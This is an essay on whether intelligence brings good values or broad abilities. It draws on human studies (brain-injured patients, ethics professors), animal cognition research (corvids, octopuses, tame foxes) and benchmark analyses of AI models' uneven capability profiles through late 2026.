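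There is some evidence that planning ahead isn't the only reason more intelligent people cooperate more. Proto and colleagues describe an experiment by Burks and others with a trust game, in which one player can send money to another, who then decides how much to send back. More intelligent people sent more. As second players, they returned more to partners who had trusted them and less to partners who hadn't. The players wouldn't meet again, so a selfish second player would send back nothing. More intelligent people therefore seem to have cared about fairness, or at least about returning favours. They may also have been following habits from everyday life, where people usually meet again.

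In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In another game, where players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent players sometimes tried to force the outcome they liked best. Their willingness to cooperate evidently depended on what they expected from their partner, which suggests they cooperated more out of planning than general goodwill.

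The distinction matters for predictions about superintelligence, because Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would cooperate in the repeated game too.

### Patients with damaged frontal lobes

Brain injuries sometimes leave people's intelligence apparently intact but change how they behave. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had lost tissue from the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes in an operation for a brain tumour. Afterwards he couldn't manage his work or personal responsibilities, and he was no better eight years later. His measured intelligence was still superior, and some people thought he was faking. Eslinger and Damasio didn't find the same changes in patients with injuries elsewhere in the frontal lobes. In later tests, EVR still understood social situations when someone described them to him.

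EVR seems to have known what to do but lost the motive to do it. He had also become a bad planner, so his case doesn't show that a good planner can have bad values. Greene and Haidt (2002) point out that patients like him are more likely to hurt themselves than to hurt other people.

The problem shows up in a card game where players choose from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry penalties of $1,250 for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card but carry penalties of $250 for every ten, a net gain of $250. Most people gradually move to the decks that make money. Patients with this kind of damage tend to keep choosing the ones that lose it, which serves no ordinary goal, kind or cruel. An IQ test can miss this problem because it doesn't require people to run their own lives.

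People who suffer similar damage in infancy can turn out much worse. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (1999), Anderson, Bechara and colleagues studied two adults who were injured before they were 16 months old. One had a tumour removed at three months. He recovered well and reached the usual milestones of infancy, but by nine he lacked motivation and had little to do with other people. Both patients did reasonably well on IQ tests, but according to Greene and Haidt, they lied, stole, neglected their children and were sometimes violent, without apparent remorse.

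Like EVR, these two did badly at the card game, but they also had poor moral reasoning, so they may not be the better examples of intelligence without morality that they first seem. University of Washington's *The Prefrontal Cortex and Moral Behavior* puts their moral reasoning at the level of a ten-year-old, and warns against drawing firm conclusions from two people. A larger study reported in University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* found that people with early damage to this region made more self-serving moral judgements. One of them said it would be fine to lie on a CV or harm an annoying boss.

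Most plausibly, the early injuries damaged something people need in order to learn morality. EVR grew up with a normal brain, so he had already learned the rules when he was injured. The other two apparently never learned them properly, perhaps because punishment didn't affect them in the usual way. Anderson and colleagues found that their bodies responded abnormally to punishment.

The same injuries harmed both moral understanding and planning, which fits Railton's view that ethical learning relies on general abilities. But the two might be harmed together only because they depend on neighbouring or overlapping parts of the brain. If so, the link comes from human anatomy, and a machine could have one without the other.

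A manipulator needs to understand people's feelings much more than to share them, and psychopathy provides some evidence that the two differ. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (2022), a meta-analysis, found that parts of psychopathy relate differently to cognitive empathy (working out what others feel) and affective empathy (being moved by it).

### The behaviour of ethics professors

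Healthy people can also fail to act on what they understand. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments to see whether ethicists behave better than their colleagues. They asked about voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails, giving to charity and belonging to academic societies. They also examined how honestly people answered the survey, and on some subjects they could compare the answers with actual behavior.

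Ethicists had somewhat stricter moral views. But *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel, 2011), an earlier announcement of the results, reported that they didn't behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any issue. They also weren't clearly more faithful to their own principles. Their behaviour matched their stated views more closely than the other two groups' did on voting, but less closely on charity.

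To check the answers about email, the researchers sent the professors messages that appeared to come from students. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reports that ethicists replied to 62% of them and non-philosophers to 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Professors who said they answered at least 98% of students' emails answered about 64% of the test messages. The finding about behaviour therefore doesn't rest only on self-reports, which were clearly unreliable.

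Other researchers repeated the survey with 417 German-speaking professors and reached broadly similar conclusions about behaviour. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) notes that this version relied on the professors' own accounts.

*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) argues that the results challenge the idea that explicit reasoning has much power to change how people act. The best alternative explanation is that different kinds of people take up ethics. If some become ethicists because they find it hard to be good, studying ethics could have improved them a lot while only bringing them level with everyone else. Only an experiment that randomly assigned people to study ethics could rule this out. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effects of intelligence, since philosophers and other professors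 are probably about equally intelligent. And the survey covered mostly everyday issues, such as how often people phone their mothers. Even if ethics professors do no better on these, hardly any of them have a goal as extreme as turning the world into paperclips.

### Minds without human social instincts

That last point is true of nearly everyone, whatever their IQ. Almost all humans inherit social instincts and grow up among people who encourage them, and comparing people with one another can't measure the effect of something they nearly all have. We can write a person's concern for others as

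$$c = a + b\,i$$

where *i* is intelligence, *b* is how much concern changes with each extra unit of it, and *a* is everything else, including those instincts. The correlations are about *b*, and they suggest that it is close to zero. They say almost nothing about how large *a* is, or where a machine would get it.

If *b* is also close to zero in machines, making a callous machine more intelligent won't make it caring. But *b* may be different in machines. Intelligence might help people to be kind by helping them understand how to act on the sympathy they already have for others. If a mind had no sympathy, understanding others better would only make it better at exploiting them.

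A moral realist could reply that human intelligence varies too little to show how intelligence affects values. Height doesn't predict which adults can reach a low shelf, because nearly all of them are tall enough. Perhaps nearly all adults are also intelligent enough to see that other people's suffering matters, so extra intelligence makes little difference to their values. This would explain the small correlations. It wouldn't explain intelligent psychopaths, unless they lack some understanding that IQ tests don't measure and a superintelligence would have.

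## What animal minds show about breadth of ability and motive

Comparing people with one another can't show which of their traits come with intelligence and which come with being human. Other animals vary much more than people do. If clever animals of very different kinds all had broad abilities and several motives, we would have some reason to expect the same of clever machines.

In this research, "intelligence" usually means the ability to learn, solve new problems and adjust to circumstances. This definition overlaps with Bostrom's, but the tests measure learning better than they measure planning.

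### Differences within a species

Researchers look for a general factor in animals as they do in people, by giving several tests to many members of one species. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed the results and found growing evidence for such a factor, especially in mice and primates. In a common set of five tests, mice learn to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, find their way through a maze, tell smells apart and navigate a pool of water. Mice that do well at one task tend to do well at the others, and a single factor usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the variance in their scores, compared with typically about 40% in humans.

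The correlations themselves are small, however. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on pairs of tests. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they consider fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals.

Both findings can be right, because a first factor's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. The formula that applied to the Irish schoolchildren's tests gives these shares:

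| Average correlation between tests | With 5 tests | With 10 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated abilities) | 20% | 10% |
| 0.185 (the animal average) | 35% | 27% |
| 0.4 (within the usual human range) | 52% | 46% |

Five tests with the average animal correlation give 35%, which is in the middle of the range for mice. The mouse figure therefore looks similar to the human one largely because mice take fewer tests. Poirier and colleagues' average is the better guide, and it suggests that animals' abilities are only loosely linked.

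The real links may be stronger than the measured ones, because animals are hard to test reliably. If *R* is the correlation between animals' scores on the same test on two occasions, then for any two tests

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

*The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) combined studies of how consistent animals' test scores are, which is measured by repeatability (*R*). This consistency affects every comparison between animals. For example, if *R* were 0.4 for each of two tests, a true correlation of 0.46 between them would appear as about 0.18.

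The links between abilities can also look too strong because a bold, hungry mouse may do better than a frightened one at everything. Burkart and colleagues describe a study of 43 mice that checked for this with 21 other measures, including swimming speed, balance and reactions to stress. Neither fear nor general activity explained the general factor. In other experiments, the factor was most closely related to selective attention, and mice that practised a demanding memory task improved their general scores, mainly because their attention improved. This fits Kovacs and Conway's suggestion that human abilities are correlated partly because many tasks need attention.

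Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, reply that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction rather than a trait animals have. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar objection. Mutualism or process overlap could produce the pattern without a general ability, as with human scores.

The evidence from chimpanzees is mixed. One team found a general factor in 99 chimpanzees, and the results held up when 86 of them took the tests again two years later. Another team gave 106 chimpanzees a similar set of tasks and found two factors instead. But that team didn't find a general factor in 105 young children either. Since humans reliably show one on other tests, the team's tasks or analysis may have missed one in the chimpanzees.

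Burkart and colleagues think that many of the negative results come from small samples. They are probably right, but their view will be hard to refute if every negative result is explained this way. Better tests on more animals would help. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) chose pigeons because researchers often give them tasks like those used with humans and other primates, and they report evidence for a general structure in pigeons too.

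### Differences between species

Abilities can be correlated across species without being correlated within a species. Expensive car models tend to have better brakes and better seats than cheap ones, but among cars of the same model, one with slightly better brakes won't usually have better seats. Similarly, chimpanzees as a species could be better than lemurs at everything, even if the chimpanzee with the best memory were no better than other chimpanzees at using tools.

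Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, compared species by searching more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food. They added published reports of deception and corrected the counts for how much researchers had studied each species. Across 62 species, correlations between the five measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, and a single factor accounted for 65% of the variance.

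These links are much stronger than those within species. They cover both social and technical skills, which counts against the idea that primate minds consist of separate abilities that evolve independently. High scores also seem to have evolved separately four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes.

Counting reports is risky because observers may be readier to see deception in a chimpanzee than in a lemur. A few kinds of primate could also be producing much of the pattern. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates, and fossil hominins*, chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans and capuchins account for 96% of recorded tool use in an earlier version of the data. However, Reader and colleagues got equivalent results when they left out the great apes, and species with high scores also did better in laboratory tests. They still warn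 that their factor may not be the same as the human one, because it describes differences between species rather than between individuals.

In *The evolution of self-control*, MacLean and colleagues (2014) avoided the problem of uneven reporting by giving the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In the first, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube open at both ends. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one. The animal passes if it goes round to an opening instead of reaching straight for the food and bumping into the wall. In the second, the animal gets used to finding food under one container, then watches the experimenter move the food to another.

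Species with larger brains tended to do better. Among primates, those with more varied diets also did better, but those living in larger groups did not. This seems to support the idea of a general ability that grows with brain size. But Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, point out that neither task tests self-control in the usual sense of giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. They also criticize the second task. Each animal attempted it only once, nine of the species never took it, and an animal picking at random among the three containers would pass a third of the time. So the study is better evidence about one basic skill, the ability to avoid reaching straight for what one sees, than about intelligence as a whole.

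### Apes and young children

If human intelligence were simply more of what apes have, young children should outperform apes on every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a reward as the experimenter moved it or judging which of two quantities was larger, and six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution.

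Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, compared with 59% for orangutans. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, while chimpanzees and orangutans each got about a third right.

Although the chimpanzees and children had similar total scores on the physical tasks, the chimpanzees were better at combining quantities and at using a stick to pull in food, while the children were better at working out causes before they acted. Herrmann and colleagues think human children have an early gift for learning from other people, not just more general intelligence, and that this gift lets them acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge.

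The social comparison was not quite fair. The experimenter was always human, so the apes had to read the signals of another species, and the children had a parent in the room. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The tests also compared toddlers with mostly much older apes. Even so, a large gap on one kind of task and none on another is hard to explain if species differ only in a single general ability. If Herrmann and colleagues are right about how children learn, human adults owe much of their wide range of skills to other people, and a clever child growing up alone would have far fewer.

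### Specialists

Some animals are exceptionally good at one thing. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, hides thousands of seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later, even under snow. Burkart and colleagues note that the memory of food-storing birds typically doesn't extend to problems it didn't evolve to solve. Natural selection can strengthen one skill without improving the rest of the mind. When every generation faces the same problem, a specialised solution is often faster and more reliable than working out the answer afresh.

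The drawback is inflexibility. Burkart and colleagues give the example of digger wasps, which measure a hole before putting a larva and its food inside. This looks intelligent, but a wasp interrupted at any point has to start the whole sequence again.

Chimpanzees may have a special talent too, although this one is disputed. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them. Ayumu still usually touched the squares in the right order, and did much better than a group of university students. Matsuzawa suggested that our ancestors might have lost this kind of memory as they gained language.

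Ayumu had an advantage in the comparison because he had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that people who practised the task could match him. His performance therefore doesn't establish that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than we do, though it is still striking, because few people would expect a chimpanzee to equal a trained human at anything involving numerals.

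Specialists are compatible with a general factor across species, because a species can have a high average and still be very uneven.

### Crows, ravens and octopuses

Apes and humans inherited much of their intelligence from the same ancestors, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays, are more informative because their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. Mammals do much of their complex thinking with the cortex, a folded sheet with six layers, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists largely of clusters of cells.

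Kabadayi and colleagues gave the transparent tube to 5 ravens, 10 jackdaws and 10 New Caledonian crows.

| Species | Correct attempts | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341.3 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |

A mind evidently doesn't need a large brain, or one built like ours, to do this. But a perfect score means the test was too easy to show how good an animal is, so ravens and chimpanzees could still differ a lot on a harder one.

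Scores on the test also depend on things that have little to do with intelligence. All of these birds had experience of transparent surfaces. Four of the bird species in MacLean and colleagues' study improved over their ten attempts, which suggests that they were still learning what a transparent wall is. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* reports similarly high scores for cats and an effect of apparatus size. Parrots, which do well at many other problems, did so badly that Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017) asked whether the test was at fault.

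The psychologist Euan Macphail argued that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence between non-human vertebrate species, because differences in senses, motivation or test conditions could always explain the results. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* reviews his claim and recommends comparing specific abilities instead. This is sensible, although Macphail's position becomes less plausible as animals are tested on more kinds of task.

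Researchers have found a growing number of abilities in corvids. Many corvids can plan detours, use or make tools, and remember who was watching when they hid their food. Ravens have also taken a version of Herrmann and colleagues' tests, and they performed much like apes on both physical and social tasks, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020).

*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) questions what such similarities mean, and criticises researchers who treat general intelligence like wings, as the same solution to the same problem in separate branches of life. Animals' mistakes are a better guide to this than their successes. Some of the corvids that failed with the tube nudged it or seemed to examine how it was attached, rather than reaching for the food as if nothing were in the way. The results show that different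 brains can produce similar abilities, but they don't show that ravens think like apes.

Octopuses are stranger still. Their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small, simple, worm-like creature. An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, more than half of them in its arms. Octopuses can learn to open jars and tell shapes apart, and some carry coconut shells to hide in. Yet most are solitary, live only a year or two, and never meet their parents.

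This fits poorly with the theory that Burkart and colleagues prefer, in which general intelligence evolves mainly in animals that grow up slowly and learn from others. An octopus has little time to learn and nobody to teach it. A rival theory is that natural selection favours general intelligence directly wherever life is unpredictable. That fits an animal with a soft body, many predators and a varied diet. But the evidence for broad ability is much weaker in octopuses than in corvids, because it consists largely of separate feats by small numbers of animals.

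So mammals, birds and octopuses are at best three independent cases in which intelligence came with a wide range of abilities. With so few cases, all three would have a wide range about 5% of the time even if only 37% of intelligent lineages did (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

The way people choose cases also favours breadth. We call ravens intelligent because they are good at many things, but treat the nutcracker's memory as a specialisation because the bird is good at only one. If breadth is part of what makes us call an animal clever, we should expect the animals we call clever to have broad abilities. The question for machines is whether a system that becomes extremely good at one difficult thing tends to become good at others. Food-storing birds suggest that, in animals, this need not happen.

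### Curiosity, play and social bonds

Burkart and colleagues explain that animals have innate goals, such as finding a safe burrow or good food, that on average lead to reproduction. These goals can fail to do so when surroundings change, as our taste for sugar and fat does in a supermarket. Many animals also pick up goals by copying others.

Curiosity is the motive that seems most likely to come with intelligence, because an animal that explores has more to learn from. Mice that score higher on tests of general ability do explore more. But giving mice drugs that reduce anxiety, or putting young mice in a dozen unfamiliar environments, made them explore more without improving their test scores. The link seems to arise because clever mice get used to new places faster.

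Some clever animals are not especially curious. Burkart and colleagues report that young orangutans are very wary of anything they haven't seen their mother or another familiar orangutan handle. This makes sense because a young orangutan can spend years learning from its mother, who already knows what is safe. An octopus has no mother to learn from, so it has to investigate for itself. How curious an animal is therefore seems to depend on how risky exploring is and whether the animal has another way to learn.

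Play is common among intelligent animals. Young apes wrestle, ravens slide down snow, and a few captive octopuses have repeatedly squirted water at floating bottles. But rats play too, and in 2022 researchers in London reported that bumblebees roll small wooden balls again and again for no reward. Play therefore appears to require little intelligence, if any.

Social bonds are the least closely tied to intelligence. Reader and colleagues found that primates living in larger groups didn't have significantly higher general scores, although they accept that group size is a crude measure of social complexity. Orangutans are among the cleverest primates but spend much of their time alone, and ants live in enormous societies despite having very small brains.

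Closely related animals make the best comparisons, because they differ in fewer ways. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and montane voles usually don't, though nobody thinks either is much cleverer. Chimpanzees and bonobos do about equally well on many cognitive tests, yet chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring communities, while neighbouring groups of bonobos often feed and travel together. In these cases, motives differ greatly without a matching difference in intelligence. Weak orthogonality would lead us to expect this, but the examples cover only the narrow range of motives that evolution produces.

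Intelligence doesn't always help an animal reproduce either. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports a connection between cognitive ability and survival. But *General cognitive performance declines with female age and is negatively related to fledging success* reports that in one wild bird species, females with better general cognitive performance raised fewer chicks until they left the nest. Evolution doesn't favor intelligence in general, so it can't be relied on to produce intelligence together with any particular motive.

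### Foxes bred for tameness

Species differ in so many ways at once that comparing them can't show what causes what. A breeding experiment can do better, and in 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began one with silver foxes near Novosibirsk in Siberia. Lyudmila Trut continued it after his death.

In each generation, the researchers allowed only the tamest foxes to breed, judging them solely by how they reacted to people. They kept a second group in which tameness didn't affect which foxes bred, and they limited the foxes' contact with people so that differences in tameness wouldn't come from upbringing. Within about six generations, some foxes in the first group were wagging their tails, whining for attention and licking the experimenters' hands.

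In 2005, Brian Hare and colleagues tested some of these foxes by hiding food in one of two containers and then pointing at the right one. Dogs are good at using this clue, while chimpanzees often do poorly. Young foxes from the tame group did as well as puppies and better than young foxes from the other group, though nobody had bred either group for this skill.

Hare and colleagues concluded that it was a by-product of selection against fear and aggression. Perhaps all foxes can use such clues to some extent, but a frightened fox is too busy watching the person to think about what the person is doing. If so, selection removed an obstacle to using an ability to understand people that foxes already had. This explanation is plausible, and it means that a test of social skill can partly measure motives. The apes in Herrmann and colleagues' study may also have been less interested in what a human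 was trying to tell them.

The experiment is famous for a larger claim, that selecting for tameness also produced floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, as in other domestic animals. Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues challenged this in 2020. They pointed out that Belyaev started with foxes from fur farms, not wild ones. The farms' stock descended from foxes that breeders in eastern Canada had kept since the late nineteenth century. Some of the supposed by-products, including white patches, had appeared in farmed foxes before the experiment began.

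Their criticism applies to the speed of the change as well as the ears and tails. The foxes may have become tame quickly because breeding on farms had already made them partly tame. But that doesn't explain the difference between the two groups in Siberia, since both had the same farmed background. A more serious problem for the pointing result is that there was only one tame group. When breeders keep a small population apart for many generations, some traits become more common by chance. To show that selection for tameness reliably improves social skill, somebody would have to breed several tame groups and find the same improvement in most of them.

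Even on a cautious reading, the foxes show that selection can greatly change an animal's attitude to humans in a few decades. The researchers selected directly for friendliness, not for intelligence, and any improvement in social skill came afterwards.

### What every animal shares

Any animal that has to find food, escape predators and reproduce needs several motives that limit one another. A hungry mouse will leave its burrow to feed, but not while an owl is overhead. A snail will also stop eating and withdraw into its shell when something touches it. Since even very simple animals have competing motives, these motives come from having a body that can starve or be eaten, not from intelligence.

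Natural selection also explains why the range of animal motives is so limited. No animal cares only about making piles of identical stones, because one that did would leave no descendants. That would be true whether or not such an animal could be highly intelligent, so the absence of such animals is not evidence against weak orthogonality.

Animals that reproduce differently can have very different motives. A worker honeybee normally has no offspring, and she will die stinging an animal that threatens the hive. Her genes survive through the queen, who is usually her mother. An AI system doesn't reproduce in either way. It continues to exist if people keep running it, and they may do so whether or not it wants to survive.

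## How uneven and how human-like the abilities of current AI systems are

Unlike people and ravens, current AI systems come from training, and researchers can give hundreds of them the same tests.

### Strange intelligence

A machine could combine brilliance and ineptitude in ways never seen in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this "strange intelligence" and contrast it with the familiar, human kind. A system is outwardly familiar if it performs like us on tasks that need intelligence. It is also inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms, but a system could perform like us using different ones.

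They reject the common view that AI progresses along a single line, from narrow programs through human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and they think any weighting of them into a single score would be arbitrary.

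Suppose system A scores 10 at maths and 2 at handling objects, while system B scores 5 at both. If maths has a weight of *w* and handling objects has the rest, A's total is

$$10w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 8w$$

This beats B's total of 5 only if *w* is above 3/8, and nothing about the two systems determines what *w* should be. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, but which environments are simple depends on the choice of computer. Even with agreed weights, equal differences in score might not be equal differences in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100.

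This is a good argument against precise rankings, but a third system that scored 10 and 6 would beat B whatever the weights. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence relies only on this sort of comparison, because it requires a system to be far ahead in practically every field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think such a system is unlikely. Like the philosopher Susan Schneider, they expect "savant" systems, which are superhuman at some things and worse than us at others, for as long as AI's architecture differs from ours. This prediction about machines could be wrong even if there is no single scale of intelligence.

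A single scale loses more information when abilities are only weakly correlated, but among AI models the correlations have been very strong.

### A strong general factor

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, maths and specialised knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. For humans, the paper gives a typical average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 and a general factor that accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

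Part of the difference comes from the tests. Models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, which makes their scores more reliable. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the tests measured spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests usually produces a stronger general factor.

The models also differed much more than people do. Some were many times larger than others, and larger models tended to do better at everything, although the gains shrank with size. In this respect, comparing models is more like comparing species, and the general factor across models is about as strong as the one Reader, Hager and Laland found across primate species.

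*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, found a similar pattern in later models. A single component accounted for about half of the variance in scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

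### Why models are hard to compare with people

Newer models are usually better at everything, and this alone can make unrelated skills look connected. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that release date accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on a test of school arithmetic and 72% on a test of advanced science. If nothing else connected the two skills, their correlation would still be about

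$$\sqrt{0.47 \times 0.72} \approx 0.58$$

Krakauer then compared each of 19 models with the score expected for its release date. The general component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the link between test scores remained. But this comparison doesn't account for differences in company spending. A richer company can buy more computing power, maths problems and coding exercises, so its models may lead on every test even if practice in one subject doesn't improve their performance in the others.

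Models also learn from much of the same internet text, and their developers know which benchmarks customers look at. Developers do something like designing a child's education around a particular set of IQ tests, which parents don't usually do.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at many tasks at once because developers pay for all of that work. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

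A second, much weaker component in Epoch AI's data slightly favours the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers to complete tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced maths. Most were versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding and similar work. Their weakness at maths didn't last. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in November 2026. Either extra work on maths or a general improvement could explain the change.

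Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialised. The general component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. However, the 64% figure comes from only four models and four tests. With so few models, the general component would account for at least 33% of the variance, and usually a good deal more, even if the scores were unrelated.

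He also subtracts the general component from the scores on five tests and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But the five tests contribute almost equally to the general component, so what is left of each model's scores has to add up to roughly zero. That forces the average correlation to be close to

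$$-\frac{1}{5-1} = -0.25$$

The average is therefore not evidence of specialisation. Difficult maths and advanced science remained positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and coding. These correlations are more interesting because the calculation doesn't determine which pairs remain positively correlated.

### Gaps that all models share

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so it can't reveal a weakness they all have. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test has no effect on the analysis. Researchers have to compare models with people to find the weaknesses they share.

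*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, based on the theory that grew out of Carroll's survey of human test scores, and weights them equally. The table shows the scores of two OpenAI models, where 100% is the standard for a well-educated adult.

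| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Maths | 40% | 100% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 40% | 40% |
| Vision | 0% | 40% |
| Hearing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed at simple tasks | 30% | 30% |
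| **Average** | **27%** | **57%** |

No educated adult has a profile like GPT-5's. A person who could pass a calculus exam but never remember a new fact the next day would have a serious brain injury. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging the scores lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the average can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile.

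Models partly make up for their poor memory by keeping very long texts in view while they work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. Byrnes also doubts that models could use this workaround to found new sciences by leaving one another notes. But if a model's notes were good enough, it could score low on memory because it works differently from us, without being less capable.

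*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also excludes the ability to act independently, and doesn't settle whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. People who do well on a reasoning test can usually also run their own lives, though EVR was an exception, but we can't presume the same of a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point about IQ tests, on which language models can already score above average without having the range of abilities that such scores suggest in a person.

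### The profile in late 2026

AI systems' abilities have changed most in maths. A few years ago, people mocked language models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. By December 2026, djbinder described the best systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of these problems in the previous few months.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an October release in which OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying enough cases, and most of the others were general proofs covering many areas of mathematics. The model fully solved about 6% of all the problems OpenAI tried, but mathematicians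 had failed to solve any of these problems.

Forecasting is a useful contrast because the questions are about messy real events and nobody can check an answer until later. Skill at prediction is also part of what Bostrom means by intelligence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals' lead grew from 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 to 20 in the second quarter of 2025. It then fell to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, which is far too small to distinguish from chance.

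Individual professionals still held the top four places in the summer, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a forecaster changed his mind after writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He notes that by July, the performance of AI agents on another test, ForecastBench, had become statistically indistinguishable from that of skilled forecasters.

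*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), published that same month, lists five remaining human advantages: reliability on long tasks, genuine novelty, calibration, efficient learning and having a body. The later results weaken two of these, novelty and calibration. A system that settles famous open problems produces something new, at least within existing fields, although this doesn't meet Byrnes's test of founding one new science after another. Calibration means that events you call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Forecasting contests reward it, so bots that tie with professionals must be reasonably good at it there, even if they are overconfident elsewhere.

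Current AI systems learn far less efficiently than people. A child of 13 has typically come across fewer than 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion word pieces, more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because the child also learns by seeing and touching things and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, AI also still struggles with things people do effortlessly, such as handling objects deftly and reliably interpreting everyday scenes.

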